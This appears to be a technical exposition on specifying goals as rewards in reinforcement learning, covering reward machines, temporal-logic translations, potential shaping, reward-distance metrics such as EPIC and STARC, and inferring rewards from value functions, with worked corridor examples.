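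A reward machine is an automaton that also specifies rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for changing state when an event occurs, and a rule for which reward to give in each state. A separate labelling function identifies the events.

Take the task "fetch the key, then open the door" in a row of three cells, K, M and D. The key is in K, the door is in D, and the agent starts between them in M. This machine expresses the task:

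| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent enters K | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Anything else | No key | 0 |
| Has key | Agent enters D | Finished | 1 |
| Has key | Anything else | Has key | 0 |

The best run goes from M to K, back to M and then to D, earning rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, M without the key has a value of 0.81, and the best action is to go left. M with the key has a value of 1, and the best action is to go right. An agent that saw only its cell would have to act the same way on both visits to M. If it always went left, it would never reach the door, and if it always went right, it would never get the key. In the product MDP, M with the key and M without it are different states, so the reward is Markov again.

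The designer can represent a hazard as a state that ends the run without reward. *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, includes optional accepting and rejecting states for this purpose. The agent can also learn faster if it has access to the machine. When it enters D without the key, it can compute the reward it would have received with the key and learn from that as well.

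A machine with finitely many states cannot keep an unlimited count, so it can't give a reward equal to the number of times the agent has visited a cell. It also depends on a labelling function to detect events. If that function doesn't detect that the agent has picked up the key, the machine never leaves its first state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes machines that work from the environment's ordinary observations, without a separate labelling function.

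### What a translation has to preserve

Alur and colleagues call a translation *optimality-preserving* if every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the original one. The translation can use the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities, and it must work for any transition probabilities.

This last condition reflects what the designer knows. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns the probabilities by acting, after the designer has chosen the reward.

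Every policy that is optimal under the reward must also have the highest possible chance of meeting the objective, but the reverse need not hold. For example, discounting makes the corridor agent take the shortest path to G, although a slower path also gets there.

### Reward 1 at the goal

The simplest translation of "reach the goal" is a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning applies this to many goals by giving the policy a target state g as an additional input and rewarding arrival at g. The value of a state is then the expectation of γ^(T−1), where T is the step on which the agent arrives, and runs that never arrive count as 0. In the four-cell corridor, the value of S0 is 0.81 when the target is G, 0.9 when it is S2 and 1 when it is S1. A full table of these values also contains information about how the environment works, which matters when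 we try to infer one from the other.

This translation is reliable if each action has only one possible result. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in any deterministic system, the best discounted value falls with distance to the target, as it did in the corridor, and is 0 if no safe route exists. An agent that maximises this value will therefore take the quickest safe route to the target whenever there is one.

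The translation can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an agent has two actions in its starting state. The slow action reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The fast action reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps the agent permanently. If the agent keeps taking the slow action, it will eventually reach the goal with probability 1, so the slow action is the right choice for the objective "eventually reach the goal".

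With a reward of 1 on arrival, the value V of the slow action satisfies

V = 0.01 + 0.99γV, so V = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99γ)

At γ = 0.9, this is 0.01/0.109, or about 0.09. The fast action has a value of 0.9, because it either succeeds on the first step or never does. The agent takes the fast action and falls into the trap one time in ten, because the discounted reward favors arriving soon, although the designer only wanted the agent to arrive.

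A larger discount factor γ helps, because the slow action becomes the better one when 0.01/(1 − 0.99γ) exceeds 0.9, or when γ is above about 0.9989. But if the slow action succeeds with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01, its value at γ = 0.999 is only 0.50, and γ must exceed about 0.99989. For any γ below 1, a small enough success probability makes the agent choose the wrong action.

A penalty for entering the trap has the same weakness as the penalty for touching lava, because the right size depends on the MDP. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 makes the agent correctly take the slow action. But if the fast action succeeds with probability 0.99, it is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, and the agent chooses the fast action over the slow one.

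Alur and colleagues prove that every discounted reward fails in some such case, including rewards that depend on the whole history. They start with an environment where one action is certain to lead to the goal and the other is certain to lead to a place where the agent waits forever. Any correct reward must give the first action a higher return, by some margin. They then change the probabilities slightly, so that the first action has a tiny chance of failing and the waiting place has a tiny chance per step of releasing the agent to the goal. The second action is now certain to succeed eventually. But for a very long time its run looks the same as waiting forever, and discounting makes everything after that time count for almost nothing. Neither return has changed enough to close the margin, so the reward still favours the first action, which is now the wrong one. The same argument works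 for safety.

Setting γ to 1 removes the preference for speed but can leave the agent with no reason to prefer one action to another, as in the corridor. An agent that picks any action with the highest value may then never reach the goal, as a two-state example in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) shows.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Murphy's reading of γ, in which the interaction stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, makes the failure easier to understand. A reward on step k then counts only if the run continues after each of the first k − 1 steps, which has probability γ^(k−1). The expected undiscounted total therefore equals the discounted return. In the example, each slow attempt at γ = 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.01, fails and ends the run with probability 0.099, and otherwise fails but allows another attempt. The chance of succeeding before the run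 ends is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), which is again about 0.09. The agent correctly maximises its chance of reaching the goal before the run stops at random, but the real environment has no such random stopping.

The same idea works when the discount factor varies between states. Alur and colleagues show how to replace several discount factors with one by adding a dead state. For example, one state can have the effect of γ = 0.9 when γ is 0.99 everywhere else if each action in that state leads to the dead state with an additional probability of 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 0.09, and the rewards of the surviving steps are multiplied by 1.1.

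Discounted problems are therefore a special case of an older problem in control theory, the stochastic shortest-path problem. The controller must bring a system to a destination at the lowest expected total cost, but each decision determines only the probabilities of the next state. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, traces the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who called it a problem of pursuit. Their pursuer had to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Eaton and Zadeh turned this into a problem with a fixed destination by treating the positions of the pursuer and target together as the state.

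Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy *proper* if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting state. They assume at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has an infinite cost from some state. Under these assumptions, the Bellman equation has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. A discounted problem fits this form if we treat rewards as negative costs and add a destination that the system enters with probability 1 − γ at every step. Every policy is then proper, because every run eventually stops. This is the easiest case, in which each update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates by at least a fixed proportion.

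An undiscounted cost of 1 per step correctly ranks the slow action above the fast one. The slow action takes 100 steps on average, while the fast one has infinite expected cost because one run in ten never reaches the goal. But if every policy has some chance of never reaching the goal, they all have infinite expected cost, and the cost doesn't distinguish a policy that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds half the time. The theorems don't cover the example either, because no policy can escape the trap.

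### Translations that work, and their conditions

A deadline solves the problem. If the task must be settled within H steps, the designer can wait until after step H, then give a reward of 1 if the run has met the objective and 0 otherwise. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this always preserves the optimal policies. Discounting doesn't change this, since every success is rewarded at the same time. The state must include a clock and whatever the task requires the agent to remember, and the deadline may change the best behaviour. In the example, with 100 steps to reach the goal, the best plan is to take the slow action for up to 99 steps and the fast one on the last step if necessary. This plan succeeds with probability 0.963.

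When an objective has no deadline, one approach is to change the MDP as well as the reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use Büchi automata, which accept a run if it takes certain marked steps infinitely often. The method covers ω-regular objectives, which include everything LTL can express. As *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) explains, each marked step has a probability 1 − ζ of ending the run with a reward. An agent that keeps taking marked steps is certain to collect the reward eventually, so the endless task becomes a reachability task.

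The designer has to choose ζ close enough to 1. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger forever and chooses once between two routes. Route A lets it do so with probability 0.4 and otherwise strands it immediately. On route B, the robot has a 0.01 probability of breaking down permanently after each visit, so it is certain to fail eventually. At ζ = 0.99, route B still collects the reward with probability 0.50, so the robot chooses it. At ζ = 0.999, that probability falls to 0.09, and the robot correctly chooses A. But if the probability of a breakdown is 0.001, ζ = 0.999 is also too low. Alur and colleagues note that the safe value of ζ always depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and that in practice people just pick a large one.

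A high ζ also makes rewards rare and late, which slows learning. In a later paper, Hahn and colleagues (2020) change the scheme to give the agent rewards earlier, and show that the new scheme amounts to a discounted reward with a biased discount. Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) use two discount factors below 1, a lower one in accepting states, where the agent earns rewards, and a higher one elsewhere. This works if the factors are close enough to 1, but how close they must be again depends on the transition probabilities. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) similarly proves that a suitable discount factor γ and upper limit on rewards exist, but a proof that they exist doesn't give the designer a value of γ to use.

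Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step removes this dependence. For reachability, Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives 0 on each step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 on each step after that. The slow action takes 100 steps on average to succeed, but this wait doesn't affect an average over an endless run. Each action's score therefore equals its probability of reaching the goal, which is 1 for the slow action and 0.9 for the fast one. A similar machine works for safety.

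Endless tasks are harder because average reward measures how often something happens rather than whether it keeps happening forever. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger and earns 1 per visit. A reliable route with a visit every 1,000 steps scores 0.001. Another route strands the robot immediately half the time and otherwise gives a visit every second step. It scores 0.25, although it is worse for the objective. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only the labels can express "return forever" in all environments. They leave open whether a machine built for the particular states and actions could.

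Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that every LTL and ω-regular objective can be translated into a long-run average reward, with the reward at each step set by a machine with memory. They first show that the memory is necessary. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise wait at home. Under any reward that depends only on the current step, a car that visits once and then waits at home for ever has the same long-run average as one that never visits, because the reward from a single trip vanishes in the average. A machine that records whether the car has made no visits, one, or more can distinguish the two by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

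In the general case, their machine identifies sets of states in which the agent can meet the objective by circulating forever. It fixes one action for each state in such a set and gives a reward of 1 on every step while the agent keeps to those actions. The robot then earns 1 per step on any reliable route, whether it visits its charger every two steps or every thousand. Because the designer doesn't know in advance which transitions are possible, the machine records each transition the agent experiences and updates the sets. This makes the machine exponentially large. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, a machine the size of the original automaton is enough.

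*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) covers a narrower class of objectives, those that no early history can rule out, such as returning to the charger again and again forever. On tasks that run continuously without resets, its average-reward method did better than methods based on discounting.

### How much experience is enough?

Even when the translation is correct, the agent learns from a finite number of trials, so its estimates of the transition probabilities will be slightly wrong. An objective is *robust* if small enough errors in these probabilities lead to only a small loss. Discounted rewards are robust, but reachability and safety objectives are not. Suppose an agent can stay in one of two rooms for ever. One is safe, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of a fire at each step. Over an endless run, the chance of avoiding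 a fire is 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. A tiny error in its estimates may lead the agent to pick the second room and get the worst possible score instead of the best. With a reward of 1 per safe step and γ = 0.9, the rooms are worth 10 and about 9.9999, so the same mistake barely lowers the agent's score.

Alur and colleagues use this mismatch to prove another impossibility result. It covers translations that change the MDP as well as the reward, but take at most one step in the original MDP for each step in the changed one. No such translation from safety to discounted reward can guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for safety. The translation by Le and colleagues can provide this guarantee because it uses long-run average reward, which isn't robust either.

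The lack of robustness also limits what a learning algorithm can guarantee. A probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm finds, with high probability, a policy within a chosen distance of the best, using a number of samples that can be bounded in advance. The bound may depend on the size of the MDP but not on its transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that they exist for an LTL objective if and only if the objective is finitary. Alur and colleagues independently proved that PAC learning is impossible for safety objectives.

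Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p per attempt, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent has seen one of these transitions, it can only guess which action is which. The chance of seeing one in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 0.1% for a million attempts when p is one in a billion. No algorithm can guarantee that a fixed N is enough, because p could always be so small that the agent is probably still guessing after N attempts. With discounted rewards, guessing does no harm when p is that small, because both actions have almost no value and either is nearly optimal.

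More knowledge of the environment restores the guarantee. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*, list earlier algorithms that rely on knowing the smallest nonzero transition probability, or which transitions are possible. It is also enough to know that the expected time to reach the target is at most L steps. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) shows that an algorithm can then stop each run after 2(L + 1)/ε steps and change the probability of success by at most ε/2. For the slow action, L is 100, so with ε = 0.1 each run can stop after 2,020 steps. A designer who knows roughly how long a task should take may therefore be able to avoid the impossibility result.

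Le and colleagues proved that an algorithm without such knowledge can still find the best policy in the limit. It solves a series of discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/k at stage k and ever smaller errors. In the slow-and-fast example, γ passes the threshold of 0.9989 after about 890 stages, but an algorithm can't detect when this has happened without the probabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses no rewards. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k, and looks for a policy within 1/2^k of the best. In the example, the assumption becomes true at stage 7, when 1/2^k falls to 1/128, below the smallest transition probability of 0.01. By then, the permitted error is smaller than the gap of 0.1 between the two actions, so only the slow one qualifies.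 The paper proves that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards.

They tested a practical version of the algorithm on nine standard problems, with ten trials each. The policies' success rates settled at a median of stage 2. On one problem, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best possible success rate began to converge only around stage 16, so it was following an optimal policy long before the bounds could show that the policy was optimal.

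## Which changes to a reward leave the goal unchanged?

If one reward function expresses a goal, infinitely many others express it too. In the corridor, a reward of 100 for entering G produces the same walk as a reward of 1. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) therefore treats an objective as a class of reward functions that specify the same thing. Which functions belong in the class depends on what we want to keep the same.

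By the loosest standard, two rewards express the same goal if they have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard requires that they rank all policies in the same order. The strictest requires that each run have the same return under both rewards. Rewards that meet a stricter standard also meet the looser ones.

The corridor with a side door shows why the loosest standard may not be enough. The door in S0 leads to H and gives a reward of 0.5, while the walk to G is worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9. If we change the door's reward to −1, the best policy is still to walk to G. But the change makes leaving by the door worse than staying in the corridor forever, which is worth 0. If somebody locks G, the best policy is to leave by the door under the old reward and to stay in the corridor under the new one.

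Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A until A becomes unreachable, then goes to C, the state the user likes least. How the reward ranks suboptimal policies also matters when the environment stays the same, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy.

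### Bonuses for progress

Designers often change a reward to make learning faster. When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that starts by acting at random may rarely receive it. Adding rewards along the way to guide the agent is called reward shaping.

A bonus for each step towards the goal can change which policy is best. Suppose every step right in the corridor earns an extra 0.5, and steps left earn nothing extra. Walking straight to G is then worth 0.81 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 2.17. Walking to S2 and then pacing between S1 and S2 for ever is worth about 2.87, because the agent keeps collecting the bonus on every second step. The best policy therefore turns back one cell short of the exit and never leaves. At γ = 0.9, this happens with any bonus above about 0.27.

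Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it kept circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

### Potential shaping

The agent can exploit the bonus because it keeps what it earned by going forward when it goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

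R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the potential of each state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After n steps, the extra return is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0. If the run ends, we set Φ to 0 in the final state, so the term is 0. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot affect.

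The same shift applies to the values of every policy:

V'π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s) and Q'π(s,a) = Qπ(s,a) − Φ(s)

All the actions in a state lose the same amount of value, so the differences between their values stay the same. The ranking of policies, including the bad ones, also stays the same. The proof doesn't use transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the agent's best policy suboptimal for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

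Φ must be 0 in final states. If H had a potential of 1 and every other state had a potential of 0, the side door would give a reward of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and the agent would take it instead of walking to G.

The same condition explains when a designer can safely add a constant to every reward. In an endless task, adding c to each step is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, and it raises every return by c/(1 − γ). In a task that can end, the final state would also need that potential, which the condition does not allow. If we add 1 to every step in the corridor, the straight walk has a return of 3.52 and staying in the corridor forever has a return of 10, so the agent never leaves.

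### The shaped corridor

We can choose any potential, including the corridor's own optimal values of 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. The shaped rewards are then as follows.

| Step | Old reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S0 right to S1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
| S1 right to S2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| S2 right to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| S0 left, into the wall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
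| S1 left to S0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| S2 left to S1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

Every correct move earns 0, and every wrong move earns a penalty equal to the gap between its Q-value and the best move's Q-value in the original table. The agent does best by avoiding all penalties, so the optimal value is 0 in every cell. The best policy is still to walk right, but neither the reward for entering G nor the value of any cell now distinguishes G from the other cells.

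Since the new optimal value is V∗ − Φ, a designer can produce any optimal values by choosing Φ, as long as G stays at 0. With potentials of −4.19, −2.1 and 0 in S0, S1 and S2, the optimal values become 5, 3 and 1. The best policy is still to walk right, but the values now fall at every step towards the exit, so a value function need not rise towards the goal.

Klassen observes that using V∗ as the potential would make learning easy. In the original corridor, it took three walks for the reward to affect the estimate for S0. In the shaped one, an agent that starts with all its estimates at 0 already has the right state values and can pick the best action from the immediate reward alone. But a designer who knows V∗ has already solved the task, so in practice the potential has to be a guess at V∗. Klassen describes a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction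 with a probability of 0.8, or in a random direction otherwise. A reasonable guess for this grid is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) use the value function from an earlier task as the potential for a new one. They prove that potential shaping also leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the agent's objective includes a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

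These theorems are about the best policy for a reward. They don't show whether an agent trained with bonuses for progress might come to want the progress for its own sake.

The shaping term includes a discount factor, and the agent must use the same one. Suppose we shape the corridor with the side door at γ = 0.9, using V∗ as before. The door then gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31, and walking right still gives 0. An agent with γ = 0.5 would leave by the door under the original reward, but it walks to G under the shaped reward.

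### Scaling and redistribution

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in every environment, as potential shaping does. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define another harmless change, called S'-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the floor in S2 is slippery, so that a step right reaches G with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in S2. The original reward gives 1 for reaching G, so a step right earns 0.8 on average. A second reward gives nothing for reaching G and 4 for slipping, so it rewards the agent only for failing to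 leave S2, but the average is still 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Every policy therefore has the same value under both rewards, and the optimal value of S2 is 0.8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.98.

The two rewards no longer give the agent the same goal if somebody repairs the floor. The agent then never slips, so the second reward is zero for every step and gives the agent no reason to walk to G. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a redistribution that was harmless in the old environment can give the affected actions any expected reward in the new one. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an impossible step, such as a jump from S0 straight to G, which matters if the step later becomes possible. Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and action, and not on where the action leads.

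In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) allow these changes to be combined in any order. They had already proved that, in a fixed MDP, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution can turn one into the other.

### Keeping only the best policies

If only the optimal policies have to stay the same, the designer has more freedom. Skalse and colleagues call the full set of permitted changes *optimality-preserving transformations*. The designer picks a new value Ψ(s) for each state, and the new reward R' must then satisfy

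Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [R'(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. In other words, the optimal actions must achieve the new values exactly, and every other action must fall short by some amount, however large or small.

If Ψ is 0 everywhere in the corridor, each step right must earn 0, as in the shaped corridor, and each step left must earn a negative reward. Potential shaping with Φ = V∗ fixes the three penalties at 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19. An optimality-preserving transformation could make them 0.001, 1,000 and 5, so it preserves which actions are mistakes but not how bad each mistake is.

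The table compares the changes, for potentials that are 0 in final states.

| Change to the reward | Return of a run | Q-values | Order of policies | Optimal policies | Safe in other environments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping, Φ = 0 at the start | Same | Shifted by −Φ(s) | Same | Same | Yes |
| Potential shaping, any Φ | Shifted by −Φ(s₀) | Shifted by −Φ(s) | Same | Same | Yes |
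| Positive scaling | Multiplied | Multiplied | Same | Same | Yes |
| Redistribution | May change | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Optimality-preserving | May change | May change | May change | Same | No |

Each of the first four changes is a special case of the last. These changes also limit what anyone can learn about an agent's reward by watching the agent, because an observer can't tell two rewards apart if both would produce the observed data equally well.

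When several rewards express the same goal, people can choose the one that is easiest to read. Gleave describes a method that searches these rewards for the one that is easiest to understand, then draws a picture of it. In the corridor example, "1 for entering G" is easier for a person to understand than the list of penalties.

### How far apart are two rewards?

A learned reward will nearly always be at least slightly wrong, so exact equivalence is too strict a test for it. Researchers therefore want to measure how far apart two rewards are. Subtracting one reward from the other, number by number, is a poor way to do this. Multiplying a reward by 100 leaves the goal unchanged, yet the result is far from the original. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces two rewards that are close together but express opposite goals.

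Another way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and see what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, and that if the agent does badly, the training may be at fault rather than the reward. If the agent does well, the result applies only to the test environment. They propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares rewards without training an agent.

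EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

Here S, S' and A are states and an action drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. The extra terms cancel any potential shaping. Raising Φ(s) by 1, for example, lowers both R(s,a,s') and the average reward for leaving s by 1, and the formula subtracts the second from the first. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps, which removes differences in scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

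In one example, two rewards for a three-by-three grid have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends. One of the rewards includes a cliff with a penalty of 4, so when the floor is slippery, its optimal policy takes a safer route with a penalty of 1. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although comparing their optimal policies on a dry floor would have shown no difference.

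Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore redistribution. STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison". One way to compute the standard form is to pick any fixed policy π and use its value function as a potential, averaging over the next state:

c(R)(s,a) = Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') − Vπ(s) + γVπ(s')]

The next steps are to divide each standard form by its size and measure the distance between the results. If π is "always go right", the standard form of the corridor's reward is the shaped corridor's reward, with 0 for each step right and −0.081, −0.171 and −0.19 for the steps left. Its size, the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.268, and dividing by it gives −0.302, −0.638 and −0.709 for the steps left. A reward of 100 for entering G gives the same three numbers, so its distance from the original is 0. A reward of −1 for entering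 G gives the same numbers with positive signs, so its distance is 2, the maximum.

Adding a penalty of 1 for walking into the end wall does not change the best policy, but the normalised penalties become 0.973, 0.154 and 0.171, and the distance from the original reward is 0.99. The distance is large because the two rewards order other policies differently. An agent that goes left or right on a coin toss in S0 and always goes right in the other cells has a value of 0.74 under the original reward and −0.17 under the new one. An agent that walks to S2 and then paces between S1 and S2 has a value of 0 under both, so it ranks below the first agent under the original reward and above it under the new one.

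### What the distances guarantee

The reason to measure the distance is to limit the *regret*, which is how much true return is lost by following the wrong reward. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward R₁, and suppose another reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that, for any STARC distance d,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂)

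where U is a constant for the environment. The bound covers any change of policy that R₂ approves of, including one that stops well short of the optimum. They also prove a lower bound. For any two rewards, some such change loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂), for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret, and the distance is 0 exactly when the rewards put all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors. However, U may be large, in which case even a small distance allows a substantial loss.

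EPIC also has an upper bound on the loss, but it scales with the size of the numbers in the reward rather than the range of returns the agent can achieve. Suppose the corridor's reward included a prize of 1,000 for the impossible jump from S0 to G. EPIC's bound would become much looser, although an agent starting in S0 could still lose at most 0.81. But EPIC needs no transition probabilities, which is useful when nobody knows which environment the agent will work in. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies score the same, and even opposite rewards cause no regret.

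Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs small enough to calculate everything exactly. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same measure of size, which is a moderate improvement. On a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, when the true distance was 0, and 1.71 between the reward and its reverse. The estimates correctly ranked the shaped version as closer, but a researcher could not have used them to decide whether two rewards were equivalent.

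A distance computed from sampled steps also depends on which steps are sampled. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze with several learned rewards and one, called Mirage, that they designed to be deceptive. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, first on steps from an agent that moved at random and then on a mixture of random and expert steps. The last column gives the true return of an agent trained on each reward.

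| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, mixed steps | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by inverse reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the three learned rewards, a smaller distance from the true reward went with a better agent, and this remained broadly true in a second maze with the wall in a different place. But on random steps, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any of the three, because a random agent rarely gets to the remote spot. The difference between Mirage and the true reward showed up in the mixed sample.

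Sampling more widely, as EPIC's standard form does, means evaluating a learned reward on steps unlike any in its training data, where its values are unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out this problem and proposes an alternative that uses the transition probabilities to avoid it. However, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that rewards for impossible steps can still affect the alternative's result. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies the related case where the sample contains only a few of the possible steps.

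All these checks compare a learned reward with the true one, which researchers rarely have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest instead comparing the rewards that different methods learn, reasoning that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. That is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes, but methods that share a false assumption about the person they learn from could all learn the same wrong reward.

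## What can be recovered from an agent's value function?

Suppose a researcher can read the value a trained agent assigns to each state. The Bellman equation links these values to the reward and the transition probabilities, so anyone who knows two of the three can often work out the third. Planning uses the reward and the transition probabilities to find the values. The researcher can instead use the values and the transition probabilities to find the reward, or the values and the reward to find the transition probabilities.

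### From values to rewards

Fix a policy, and let R(s) be the reward the agent expects on its next step from state s. Let T be the table of probabilities with which the policy takes the agent from each state to each other state. If we write the values and rewards as columns of numbers, the Bellman equation is V = R + γTV, and moving the last term across gives

R = V − γTV = (I − γT)V

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged. In words, the reward in a state is its value minus the discounted value the agent expects to have one step later.

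Finding R from V takes only multiplication and subtraction. Finding V from R means inverting I − γT, which is always possible when γ is below 1. An observer who knows the policy, the transition probabilities and γ can therefore compute either the values or the expected rewards from the other. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same formula for Q-values, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a version that also covers continuous states.

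The table applies the formula to the corridor for the policy "always go right". The last three columns show what observers would find if they assumed different discount factors. The agent's actual discount factor is 0.9.

| Cell | Value | Value of next cell | Reward, assuming γ = 0.9 | Reward, assuming γ = 0.8 | Reward, assuming γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
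| S1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| S2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We recover the corridor's reward exactly if we use the right discount factor. An observer who assumes 0.8 infers rewards of 0.09 in S0 and 0.1 in S1, although neither state has a reward, and one who ignores discounting infers negative rewards there. In general, assuming γ' when the agent uses γ adds (γ − γ') times the expected value of the next state to each inferred reward.

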